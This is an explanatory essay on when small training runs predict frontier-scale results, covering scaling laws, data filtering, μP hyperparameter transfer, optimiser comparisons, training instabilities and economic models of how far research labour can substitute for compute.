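A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted scaling laws to fairly small runs and recommended putting most additional compute into bigger models. This famous extrapolation turned out to be wrong. In 2022 the Chinchilla study (named after its model), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, found that parameters and data should grow at about the same pace.

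Gundlach and colleagues work out the cost of the mistake by taking Chinchilla's formula for loss as correct, with N parameters and D tokens:

loss = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

Their formulas for the two rules give these allocations:

| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan: parameters, tokens | Chinchilla: parameters, tokens | Extra compute under Kaplan for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.27 billion, 6.2 billion | 0.23 billion, 7.3 billion | 1.0 times |
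| 10²² | 41 billion, 40 billion | 5.2 billion, 323 billion | 3.4 times |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion, 139 billion | 41 billion, 4.0 trillion | 18 times |

At 10²⁴ FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a large model too little data. The model's limited size adds only 0.03 to the loss, but the shortage of data adds 0.31. Under the Chinchilla rule, the two contributions are nearly equal, at 0.10 from size and 0.12 from data. At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules nearly agree, so a team working at that scale would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

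Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's models and partly to two of the team's choices. First, Kaplan and colleagues measured model size without counting embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. These parameters make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. For example, Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer has 29 million parameters, and 12.9 million of them are embeddings, for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens at a width of 256. Second, Kaplan's team fixed the length of the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises, and this made it too long for short runs. Both choices could have been corrected without a larger run, so the episode also shows the risk of careless small experiments.

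It's also unclear how much compute developers wasted, since many never disclosed which rule they followed. Gundlach and colleagues therefore don't treat their 3.7-times figure as proof of what happened.

### Data quality and data mixtures

Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks that most of the measured progress probably came from better data, drawing on a case made by the researcher Beren Millidge. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that would be a reduction of about a millionfold, which seems too large to come from design changes, because the two models have fairly similar designs. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on it.

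In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. This overstates the saving, because the 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Ho also points out that models improved over the previous year although training compute hardly grew, which scale-dependent methods can't easily explain. But Ho thinks both explanations are important and isn't sure that either fits the numbers.

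Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models using combinations of seven model recipes and seven public text collections dating from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and updating the model recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent.

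Patel and Han doubt that this holds at every scale. If it did, small experiments would be enough to find much of the remaining progress. But many changes to model recipes mattered because they kept training stable or saved memory in bigger runs, and small tests don't measure those benefits. A large model may also gain less from careful selection of training text, because it has the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good.

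In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared models trained on 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, with models trained on five filtered versions of the same text. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of it. The unfiltered text produced the worst models when compute was limited, but the best when there was enough compute and the models had at least 330 million parameters. A long run on filtered text has to repeat the same documents many times, while a model can still learn something new from the unfiltered text. Sufficiently large models even improved when the researchers added documents whose words were in random order, although a model with 15 million parameters got worse.

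The crossover requires more compute as the collection grows. With a billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook filtered text after about one pass through a collection of 670 million tokens, and after about ten passes through one of 10 billion. By the six-FLOP rule, the second run used 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a week on one H100 at top speed. Mohri and colleagues predict that for 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at around 10³⁰ FLOP. They put current frontier pretraining at about 5 × 10²⁶, so filtering should remain worthwhile for some time. The prediction extrapolates to a collection 24,000 times larger, so the exact threshold is a guess. The reversal is well supported at the scales they tested, and it means a small trial can pick the wrong dataset for a large run.

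Data mixtures, the proportions of web text, code, mathematics and so on, raise the same difficulty. Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens of excellent mathematics and makes it 10% of the mixture. A trial run of 100 billion tokens uses a tenth of the mathematics once. A full run of 20 trillion tokens goes through all of it 20 times, and Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work in which the benefit of repetition began to diminish after about four passes. A small trial can imitate the repetition by using a smaller sample of each source, but it can't reproduce the large model's capacity to memorise the repeated text. This research can take a lot of compute even for an open project such as Olmo 3.

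### Abilities that only capable models have

Some methods rely on abilities that small models lack. Epoch AI mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback and training in step-by-step reasoning, both of which would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2. Researchers could have thought of these methods while models were small, and in some cases did, but they needed larger models to find out whether the methods worked.

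Reasoning training might fail if the model rarely solves the problems it is trained on. In a common set-up, a model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. If all 16 fail, they have the same score and the model learns nothing. For a model that solves a given problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%, so nearly all the compute it uses on such problems produces no learning. For a model that succeeds one time in five, the chance is 97%.

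Easier problems would help the weaker model, but the researcher would then be studying a different task. Forethought notes that in several studies small models had lower performance ceilings and varied too little in what they tried, but it considers the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. A clean test is difficult because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and mid-training, and differences in either could explain the result.

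Pretraining compute seems to limit what later stages can achieve. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best benchmark scores attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. The limits they fitted to older models also held for newer ones on four of six benchmarks, with errors below 2%. In mathematical reasoning, however, newer models kept exceeding the old limits, so post-training or better data can sometimes raise them.

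Researchers can avoid pretraining by starting from a released model, but then they can't find out how a method would work on a model more capable than any available.

### Reinforcement learning on language models

Reinforcement learning can take a lot of compute to study, even when researchers start from a finished model. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, including 100,000 for a single run. A university group with four of these chips would need over eleven years to do the same work.

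They wanted to know which training choices still look good with a lot of compute. For a fixed model and dataset, they described the share of problems solved, R, by a curve that rises and then levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the total gain, and B is the steepness. For example, two methods might both start at 0.30 with B = 2. The first has a ceiling of 0.52 and a C_mid of 2,000 GPU-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 0.61 and a C_mid of 4,000 GPU-hours.

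- After 4,000 GPU-hours, the first method leads by 0.48 to 0.46.
- After 16,000 GPU-hours, the second leads by 0.59 to 0.52.

The midpoints are invented, but the ceilings are Khatri and colleagues' estimates from before and after they switched the model's final layer to more precise arithmetic. They also found real reversals. Small batches looked better early on but fell behind later, and letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score. Several popular adjustments, such as different ways of averaging the loss, mostly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling.

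Khatri and colleagues ran their first comparisons for only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, partly because some of the choices they were comparing made training unstable beyond that point. Promising choices were then tested in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The researchers left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because early results were a poor guide to later ones, so someone with only 1,000 GPU-hours could not have fitted a usable curve.

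Stable recipes were predictable after that. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely matched the second 50,000. This is a good result, but it extends one run of one model by a factor of two. Predicting how the same recipe will work on a much larger model is harder. A larger mixture-of-experts model passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The curve again fitted well, but it had to be estimated from the larger model's own training rather than the smaller model's.

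### Instabilities in very large runs

A frontier-scale run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, as *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and it may become unstable without any immediate sign in the loss. When instability does show, it is often as a loss spike, a sudden jump in a curve that had been falling smoothly. Some spikes disappear by themselves, but after others engineers have to go back to a saved copy of the model and lose the training done since.

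Short training runs can miss failures that appear late in training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) counts spikes across a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters. In the earlier model K2-V2, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training, compared with only 52% in the most similar new model, which has 32 billion parameters. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes "time-bomb" spikes that build up slowly and appear only after prolonged training, even in designs that avoid most of the spikes that build up faster.

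Mixture-of-experts models can also fail when the work is split too unevenly among their experts. In the first few large runs for Trinity Large, a model from the company Arcee, the loss at first fell normally and the experts shared the work fairly evenly. The split then became more and more uneven until some experts collapsed, and the loss and test scores stopped improving. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), several fixes helped for a while, but the problem returned. The team then adopted a new balancing method that it had tested only briefly at very small scale. It also added a stabilising term to the loss, but a bug set the term's weight to zero. Because the team made several changes at once and each full-size run is so expensive, it is hard to tell which change mattered.

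Some training instabilities can be reproduced in small models. *MSign* (2026) reproduced one kind of collapse, which starts in the attention layers, in four models with between 5 million and 3 billion parameters. The smallest failed at around step 30,000 and the largest at around step 3,000, but in all four the gradients grew explosively just before the failure. A change to the optimiser prevented the collapse in every model. Once engineers understand a failure this well, they can test remedies on one chip. They still need a long, large run to discover new failures and to check that a remedy lasts. The developers of Kimi K2, for example, had to train the model on 15.5 trillion tokens before they could report that their modified version of the Muon optimiser had prevented loss spikes.

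## When small experiments predict large ones

Researchers would need far fewer large runs if small ones reliably predicted their results. Transfer across scale means that a result found in a small run still holds in a large one. Whether somebody with one chip can improve a frontier-scale model depends on this transfer, which can fail even when the small experiment contains no mistakes.

### Curves that cross

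Suppose that a researcher compares two training methods and counts compute, C, in units of the small run. Their reducible losses (the part of the loss that more compute can remove) are:

Method A: C^(−0.05)

Method B: 1.05 × C^(−0.06)

B starts 5% worse but improves slightly faster. The two are equal when C^0.01 = 1.05, which gives C = 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131.

| Compute | Loss with A | Loss with B | B's compute-equivalent gain over A |
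|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.915 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.797 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.694 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.562 | 0.526 | 3.8 |

Someone who tests both methods once, at C = 1, will drop B. A single test at C = 100 still slightly favours A. But at C = 100,000, a developer who chose A would need 3.8 times as much compute to match B.

In tests at two sizes, B's loss is 1.050 times A's at C = 1 and 1.026 times A's at C = 10, so the ratio falls by about 2.3% for every tenfold increase in compute. The researcher can extend this trend to estimate that the losses become equal at about C = 131, without training a model that large.

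The prediction is very sensitive to noise. If each measured ratio can be off by 0.005, the same two tests could put the crossing anywhere from 44 to about 1,900. With errors of 0.01, the crossing could appear at 27 billion, and the researcher would reasonably conclude that B is useless. A wider range of sizes helps a lot. With errors of 0.005, tests at C = 1 and C = 100 would put the crossing between 83 and 266.

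Small errors in loss matter because loss falls slowly as compute grows. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen et al., 2025) notes that the power-law exponent relating the two may be as low as 0.05 for language models. At that exponent, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in estimated compute.

A series of small runs need not take much more compute than its largest run. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes a system that compares architectures by training each at five compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP and fitting a curve to the five losses. One series takes 1.44 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 40 hours on an H100 at top speed. This assumes one run per budget, with settings taken from a standard model. A very different architecture may need its own settings, and searching for them takes many more runs.

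The choice of formula also affects the prediction. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several scaling laws to cheap runs and used them to predict 112 expensive ones. Its new formula was off by 0.60% on average, and the Chinchilla formula by about 2.3%. Some of this error would cancel when comparing two methods, since the formula may be wrong about both in the same way, but many real improvements are no bigger than 2.3% of the loss.

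### Why the best learning rate changes with width

A good method can also look bad in a large model because its settings were right only for the small one. The learning rate is the most important example. Under the usual rules for setting up a network, its best value changes as the network gets wider, and a rate that works well in a narrow network may make a wide one fail.

Each neuron in a hidden layer adds up n products of a weight and an input, where n is the width of the previous layer. Before training, the weights are random and the products partly cancel, so for weights of a given size the sum grows only as √n. Starting weights are usually scaled by 1/√n to compensate.

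Changes made during training don't cancel in the same way. Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. The direction of each move depends on the weight's input, so the changes tend to push the neuron's output the same way. If the inputs have a size of about 1, one step changes the output by up to n times the learning rate. With a rate of 0.01:

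- Width 256: 256 × 0.01 = 2.56
- Width 4,096: 4,096 × 0.01 = 40.96

The real changes are smaller because the moves never line up perfectly, but they still grow in proportion to width. To keep them steady, the learning rate must shrink in proportion to 1/width. The wide network is 16 times as wide as the narrow one, so its rate should be 0.01/16 = 0.000625, which brings the change back to 2.56.

Lowering the rate for the whole network would create a new problem. Each token selects one row of the embedding table, so there is no sum over n at that point and no growth to offset. With a sixteenth of the learning rate, the embeddings of a very wide model would hardly learn. The maximal update parameterization, usually written μP, therefore has a separate rule for each kind of weight. It aims to make every layer learn as fast as it can without its output growing out of control as width increases.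 Starting from a rate of 0.01 everywhere at width 256, the rules for Adam give these values at width 4,096:

| Weights | Size of starting weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | Unchanged | 0.01 |
| Hidden layers | Divided by 4 | 0.000625 |
| Output layer | Divided by 16 | 0.000625 |

μP also changes attention. Standard transformers divide attention scores by the square root of a head's width, which is right for unrelated vectors. The vectors become correlated during training, so μP divides by the width itself.

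The rules came from the theory of infinitely wide networks that learn features. A developer sets up a small model according to μP, searches for its best settings, and copies them to the large model with the adjustments above.

### The original test and later extensions

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) reported the first large tests of this procedure. In simple image classifiers, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192 under the standard rules, but stayed the same under μP. The researchers then tuned a model of about 40 million parameters at width 256 and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and width 4,096. The search took 7% of the compute used to pretrain the large model. The resulting model had a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model retrained with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as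 well as a GPT-3 model twice its size.

The researchers disclosed flaws in the comparison. They had accidentally given the retrained model a different way of encoding token positions, and they trained the μP model with more precise arithmetic after it kept failing. These differences may explain some of the improvement.

"Tensor Programs V" compared two ways of choosing settings for a machine translation model. The same amount of compute could test either 5 combinations of settings on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. Over 25 repeats of each search, the median translation score was 35.33 when settings were copied from the narrow model under μP and 35.00 when they were tuned directly on the full model. Training failed when the settings were copied without μP.

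μP is useful only because the best settings stop changing at a much smaller width than the loss does. Settings tuned on a narrow network can therefore still suit a wider one that reaches a lower loss. This is a little surprising, and *Tensor Programs V* left the reason as an open question. Transfer generally required a width of at least about 256 and at least 5,000 training steps, and it did not work well for settings that prevent overfitting, whose best values depend on the amount of data.

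The original rules mainly concern width. *Don't be lazy* (2025) found that the best learning rate changed with depth both under standard μP and when each layer's contribution was divided by the square root of the depth. Its proposed method, CompleteP, divides each contribution by the depth itself. Qiu and colleagues applied the same principle to several other optimisers and transferred learning rates from 3-layer to 192-layer transformers.

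Mixture-of-experts models can grow in more ways than dense models. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) extended μP to them, and *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers* (Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) added rules for depth and for the number and size of the experts. In tests on a billion tokens, good settings transferred across models with 51 million to 2 billion parameters, provided that the fraction of experts active for each token stayed the same. Each expert processes about a quarter of the tokens in a batch if one in four is active, but only about a 64th if one in 64 is, so the same settings are unlikely to suit both cases.

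Each optimiser also needs its own version of the rules. For Muon, the correct learning rate for a hidden layer depends on the ratio of its output width to its input width. If both widths grow 16-fold, the ratio and the correct rate stay the same, but applying Adam's rule would make the rate 16 times too low.

### Optimisers whose advantage may shrink

This kind of mistake could explain why researchers disagree about whether newer optimisers are still worth using in large models. The team that scaled up Muon found it twice as compute-efficient as AdamW, but *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives and found much smaller gains.

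They trained models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times as much data as Chinchilla's rule recommends. In the smaller models, they varied each optimiser's settings one at a time until no change helped. They then fitted formulas to the best settings and used the formulas to choose settings for the largest model. They calculated each optimiser's speedup over AdamW by dividing the number of tokens AdamW needed to reach the same loss by the number that optimiser needed.

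Part of the reported advantage came from a poor baseline, because several earlier studies had run AdamW with settings from the GPT-3 recipe. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made training up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast. The best were Muon, SOAP and other optimisers that treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each weight separately. Their speedup fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that at 7 billion parameters, with Chinchilla's recommended amount of data, Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW.

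Qiu and colleagues suspected that the settings were the cause. They used four models in a similar size range, from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned every optimiser thoroughly on the smallest model, then scaled the learning rates by μP and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. Muon, SOAP and a third matrix-based optimiser, Shampoo, kept a speedup of around 1.4 at all four sizes. When they left the settings unchanged as the models grew, the advantage quickly disappeared. When they scaled Muon by a rule that works for AdamW, its speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1.

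This shows that bad scaling rules can make a steady advantage look like a shrinking one. It doesn't prove that this happened to Wen and colleagues, who had adjusted their settings for size. They also ran a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters and found that their extrapolated settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. But with an exponent of 0.05, the difference between a speedup of 1.4 and one of 1.1 is only about 1.2% of the loss, so slightly worse settings for Muon could account for much of that difference. The studies also used different batch sizes and amounts of data. Neither went beyond 1.4 billion parameters, so the prediction for 7 billion remains an extrapolation.

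Wen and colleagues found other ways in which a small test can mislead. Researchers often stop unpromising runs early to save compute, but in these experiments the loss curves of different optimisers sometimes crossed several times as the learning rate was lowered towards the end of training. The best optimiser also depended on the amount of data. Muon was best at up to four times Chinchilla's recommendation, but SOAP and Kron, another matrix-based optimiser, overtook it at eight times.

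The researchers' hardware may also have affected the ranking. A separate study found two other optimisers better than Muon, and Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to that study's small batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, which suit a group with one to eight H100s. Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 tokens to keep 128 chips busy, and larger batches favour matrix-based optimisers such as Muon. A group with few chips may therefore choose a different optimiser even if its experiments are careful.

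### Choosing data with small models

Data selection is a harder test, because no theory like μP predicts how the results should change with scale. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 versions of the pretraining data that differed in sources, filtering and deduplication. They used 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, which made 1,050 models and took about 820,000 H100-hours. They trained the largest model on every dataset, so unlike most developers, they could check what would have happened if they had chosen a different one.

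One study ranked datasets by the average score of a small model trained on each, using ten multiple-choice tests, and checked how often the better dataset in each pair also produced the higher-scoring model at a billion parameters. Models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of the 300 pairs right, using roughly 2% of the compute of the large run. About 60 pairs were wrong, compared with the 150 expected from random guessing. This accuracy is useful for discarding bad datasets, but less useful for choosing between the best two.

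Testing at several sizes should in principle predict better than ranking at one size, which can't reveal whether trends cross. But none of the eight scaling-law methods that Magnusson and colleagues tried gave better decisions than a single-size ranking for the same compute. They often saw trends cross, but had difficulty telling real crossings from noise. For some datasets, accuracy at a billion parameters varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points. As in the example of methods A and B, a fitted slope helps only if the measurements are precise enough.

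Better measurements can improve predictions from small experiments with less compute than larger models would need. A small model may fail nearly every programming problem, so its accuracy shows no difference between datasets. But it may still give the right answer a probability of 0.002 after training on one dataset and 0.001 after training on another. When Magnusson and colleagues used these probabilities for two sets of programming problems, their choices between datasets went from little better than chance to about 80% correct. For some benchmarks, they reached about 80% with 0.01% of the large run's compute. Using probabilities did not help with two mathematics benchmarks, where small models still couldn't predict which dataset would give the higher accuracy.

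In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise comparing datasets by training on each with the same settings. Engineers will tune the final run to the chosen dataset, so datasets should be compared by how well they perform after tuning. In one of their tests, a web dataset beat a more strictly deduplicated version of itself at one learning rate but lost to it at a slightly higher one.

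Their explanation starts from a single training step with learning rate η. The change in loss on test text is approximately −ηa + η²b/2. Here a measures how well the training text points the model in the right direction, and b measures how much the curvature of the loss surface gets in the way. With invented numbers:

| Learning rate | Dataset 1 (a = 1.0, b = 400) | Dataset 2 (a = 0.9, b = 200) |
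|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −0.000098 | −0.000089 |
| 0.002 | −0.0012 | −0.0014 |

Dataset 1 lowers the loss more than dataset 2 at the small learning rate but less at the large one. At very small rates the curvature term almost vanishes and only *a* matters. Wang and colleagues expected *a* to depend less on model size.

Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The small models then learn badly, but this doesn't matter because they are only used for experiments. The team tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the large models separately for each one, in a project of more than 20,000 runs. With ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With rates below 0.0001, it was above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model tested.

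This is a big improvement for a change that needs no extra compute, but the largest models had only about a billion parameters and saw each document once. Training at a low learning rate mostly measures how closely the training text resembles the test text, so it probably wouldn't have predicted the reversal Mohri and colleagues found between filtered and unfiltered text.

### Reproducing instabilities in small models

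Many training instabilities first appeared in very large models, but small experiments can reproduce some of them. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that raising the learning rate can produce two of them in small transformers.

In one type of training failure, attention scores grow until each token attends to only one other. Attention weights are proportional to eˢ, where s is the score, so a token whose score is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. Engineers had already solved this problem in a 22-billion-parameter image model by rescaling the vectors used to calculate the scores. The same remedy worked in the small models. With it, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully even at the extremely high learning rate of 0.3. μP kept the best learning rate steady as models grew,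 but did not prevent the failure at high learning rates.

Wortsman and colleagues then predicted that a larger model would fail without the remedy. Every earlier run whose largest attention score passed about 10,000 had failed. They fitted a curve to the largest scores in models of different sizes, and it implied that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass this threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained the model and it failed, with a largest score close to the curve's estimate. This is only one prediction, but it is more convincing than an explanation found afterwards because they made it before the run.

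The same approach revealed an unexpected problem. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size plus a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸, to prevent division by zero. In the experiments, gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew. When their typical size falls to 10⁻⁸, the constant cuts updates in half, and at 10⁻⁹ it cuts them by about 91%. Lowering the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of the 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3. The loss of small models alone would have given no reason to change it.

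These experiments covered failures that develop slowly, and Wortsman and colleagues did not study sudden loss spikes.

### Where transfer has held and failed

Small experiments have predicted large ones most reliably for changes that leave the slope of the scaling curve unchanged. Transformers and LSTMs have different slopes, but Gundlach and colleagues found almost the same slope for a modern transformer and for one without four of the main design changes made since 2017. Methods with parallel curves keep their ranking at every size, so one careful comparison is enough to rank them. But researchers can only learn that the curves are parallel by testing several sizes, and Gundlach and colleagues tested only very small models.

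Settings have transferred well when theory predicts how they should change with model size and the small model is not too small. But the theory describes infinitely wide networks, and some optimisers behave differently at practical widths. Qiu and colleagues found that the best learning rate for SOAP and some versions of Shampoo drifted under μP until they applied the optimiser to fixed-size blocks of each matrix. They also advise checking μP's learning rates with further experiments when data grows along with the model and width increases more than tenfold.

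Small experiments have most often failed to predict large ones when something other than model size changed between them. The settings might suit only one of the methods being compared, the large run might use more tokens per parameter or repeat its data, or the small model might be unable to do the task. Researchers can avoid some of these failures with little extra effort by tuning each method separately, keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters the same, and measuring the probability a model assigns to the right answer instead of whether it gives that answer.

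Nearly all the public evidence also comes from training runs far smaller than those at the frontier. The largest runs in DataDecide used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and a 10²⁶ FLOP run uses about 140,000 times as much. In the example of methods A and B, a difference of 0.01 in the exponent reversed the ranking over a slightly smaller jump, from C = 1 to C = 100,000.

A developer can reduce the jump from small experiments to the final run by testing at intermediate sizes. To compare two methods for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, it might train each with 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of that budget. The six runs would take 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.2% of the final run's compute, which is worth using to avoid a bad choice. A university group with four A100s would need 56 years to run the same tests.

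## What extra labour achieves when compute is fixed

More researchers could not make four A100s finish 56 years of work any sooner, but they might avoid some of that work by using smaller runs to predict what will work best, or by catching mistakes before a run starts. How much this helps depends on how far research labour can replace compute, and economists have a standard formula for such questions.

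### A production function with a ceiling

A production function gives the output of an activity for any combination of inputs. The usual choice in this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of research progress, K is compute and L is labour, and each equals 1 today. Starting from today's levels, 1% more compute raises Y by about α%, where α is a weight between 0 and 1, and 1% more labour raises Y by about (1 − α)%. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ = −0.4 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.71.

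If ρ is negative, extra labour eventually stops helping. L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, which leaves only the compute term:

Y → [αK^ρ]^(1/ρ) = α^(1/ρ)K

With compute fixed at K = 1, progress can never be more than α^(1/ρ) times as fast as today.

If ρ = −0.4 and labour rises 900-fold, a compute weight of 0.5 gives Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × 900^(−0.4))^(−2.5) ≈ 4.8. The weights in the table are invented for illustration. The lowest might suit theorists who occasionally use a chip, and the highest a team that mostly trains large models.

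| Labour | Output, α = 0.05 | Output, α = 0.5 | Output, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 30 times | 21 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 900 times | 235 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 1,789 | 5.7 | 1.3 |

The same increase in labour makes one kind of research 235 times faster and another only 1.3 times faster, although ρ is the same for both.

Spending gives a rough idea of α for a whole company. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget to minimise costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in output from 1% more of that input. MiniMax's three-to-one ratio of research compute to staff spending would put α near 0.75. At ρ = −0.4, the ceiling would then be about 2. But this assumes the company could have bought more useful labour at the going price, and the best researchers are hard to find at any salary.

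### An estimate borrowed from manufacturing

The value −0.4 comes from US manufacturing. Researchers at Epoch AI, who knew of no good estimate for AI research, cited Oberfield and Raval's estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in that sector is 0.7. The Epoch AI researchers argued that complementarity this strong would soon stop AI software from improving itself without more chips.

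In his reply, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson assumes α = 0.5 throughout. The ceiling is then very sensitive to ρ. It is 2 at ρ = −1, about 6 at −0.4, 32 at −0.2 and 1,024 at −0.1. Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, so even if one of them applied to AI research, the ceiling could be anywhere from about 2 to 100.

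Davidson also doubts that economists' estimates of ρ apply. They typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, far less than a 900-fold change. The estimates also reflect the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that replacing median employees with people as good as the top employee would speed up progress sixfold.

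Estimates over longer periods also tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around the input that has become plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. This seems optimistic where reorganising means finding out which small experiments predict the results of large ones, because finding that out also requires running experiments.

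Davidson's last objection is that a low ceiling on progress is implausible. If trillions of superhuman researchers joined an AI company tomorrow, Davidson thinks they could improve experiments and code enough to make progress at least ten times as fast. On this view, ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could still believe in a low ceiling.

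Davidson adds that values of ρ in this range make little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That holds for small increases in labour. With α = 0.5 and ten times the labour, output rises 2.8 times at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2 times at ρ = 0. But with 900 times the labour, output rises 10 times and 30 times respectively, which is already a large gap for planning.

### Estimating the elasticity from AI companies

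Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research directly. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' time over the period. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee, and one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio. If companies minimise costs, the relationship is:

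ln(compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The slope σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58. At that value the two are strong substitutes, and extra labour can keep raising research output without limit even when compute is fixed.

They then measured compute as the number of frontier-scale experiments each company could run, dividing its research compute by the compute of its training runs. They did this because useful experiments may have to grow as frontier models do. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is the elasticity when companies must use inputs in fixed proportions.

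The two versions disagree because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose. With invented numbers, suppose that over several years:

- Wages stay the same and the price of a FLOP falls tenfold.
- Research compute and the size of a frontier run both grow 500-fold.
- The number of employees grows by a quarter.

The same company can look very flexible or almost completely inflexible, depending on whether we measure compute per employee or frontier-scale experiments per employee. Compute per employee has risen 400-fold in response to a tenfold price change, which gives an elasticity of ln 400 / ln 10 ≈ 2.6. But a frontier-scale experiment now costs 50 times as much, and the number of such experiments per employee has fallen by only 20%, which gives an elasticity of ln 1.25 / ln 50 ≈ 0.06.

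If α = 0.5, a 900-fold rise in labour would make progress about 300 times faster if the elasticity is 2.58, but no faster if it is zero.

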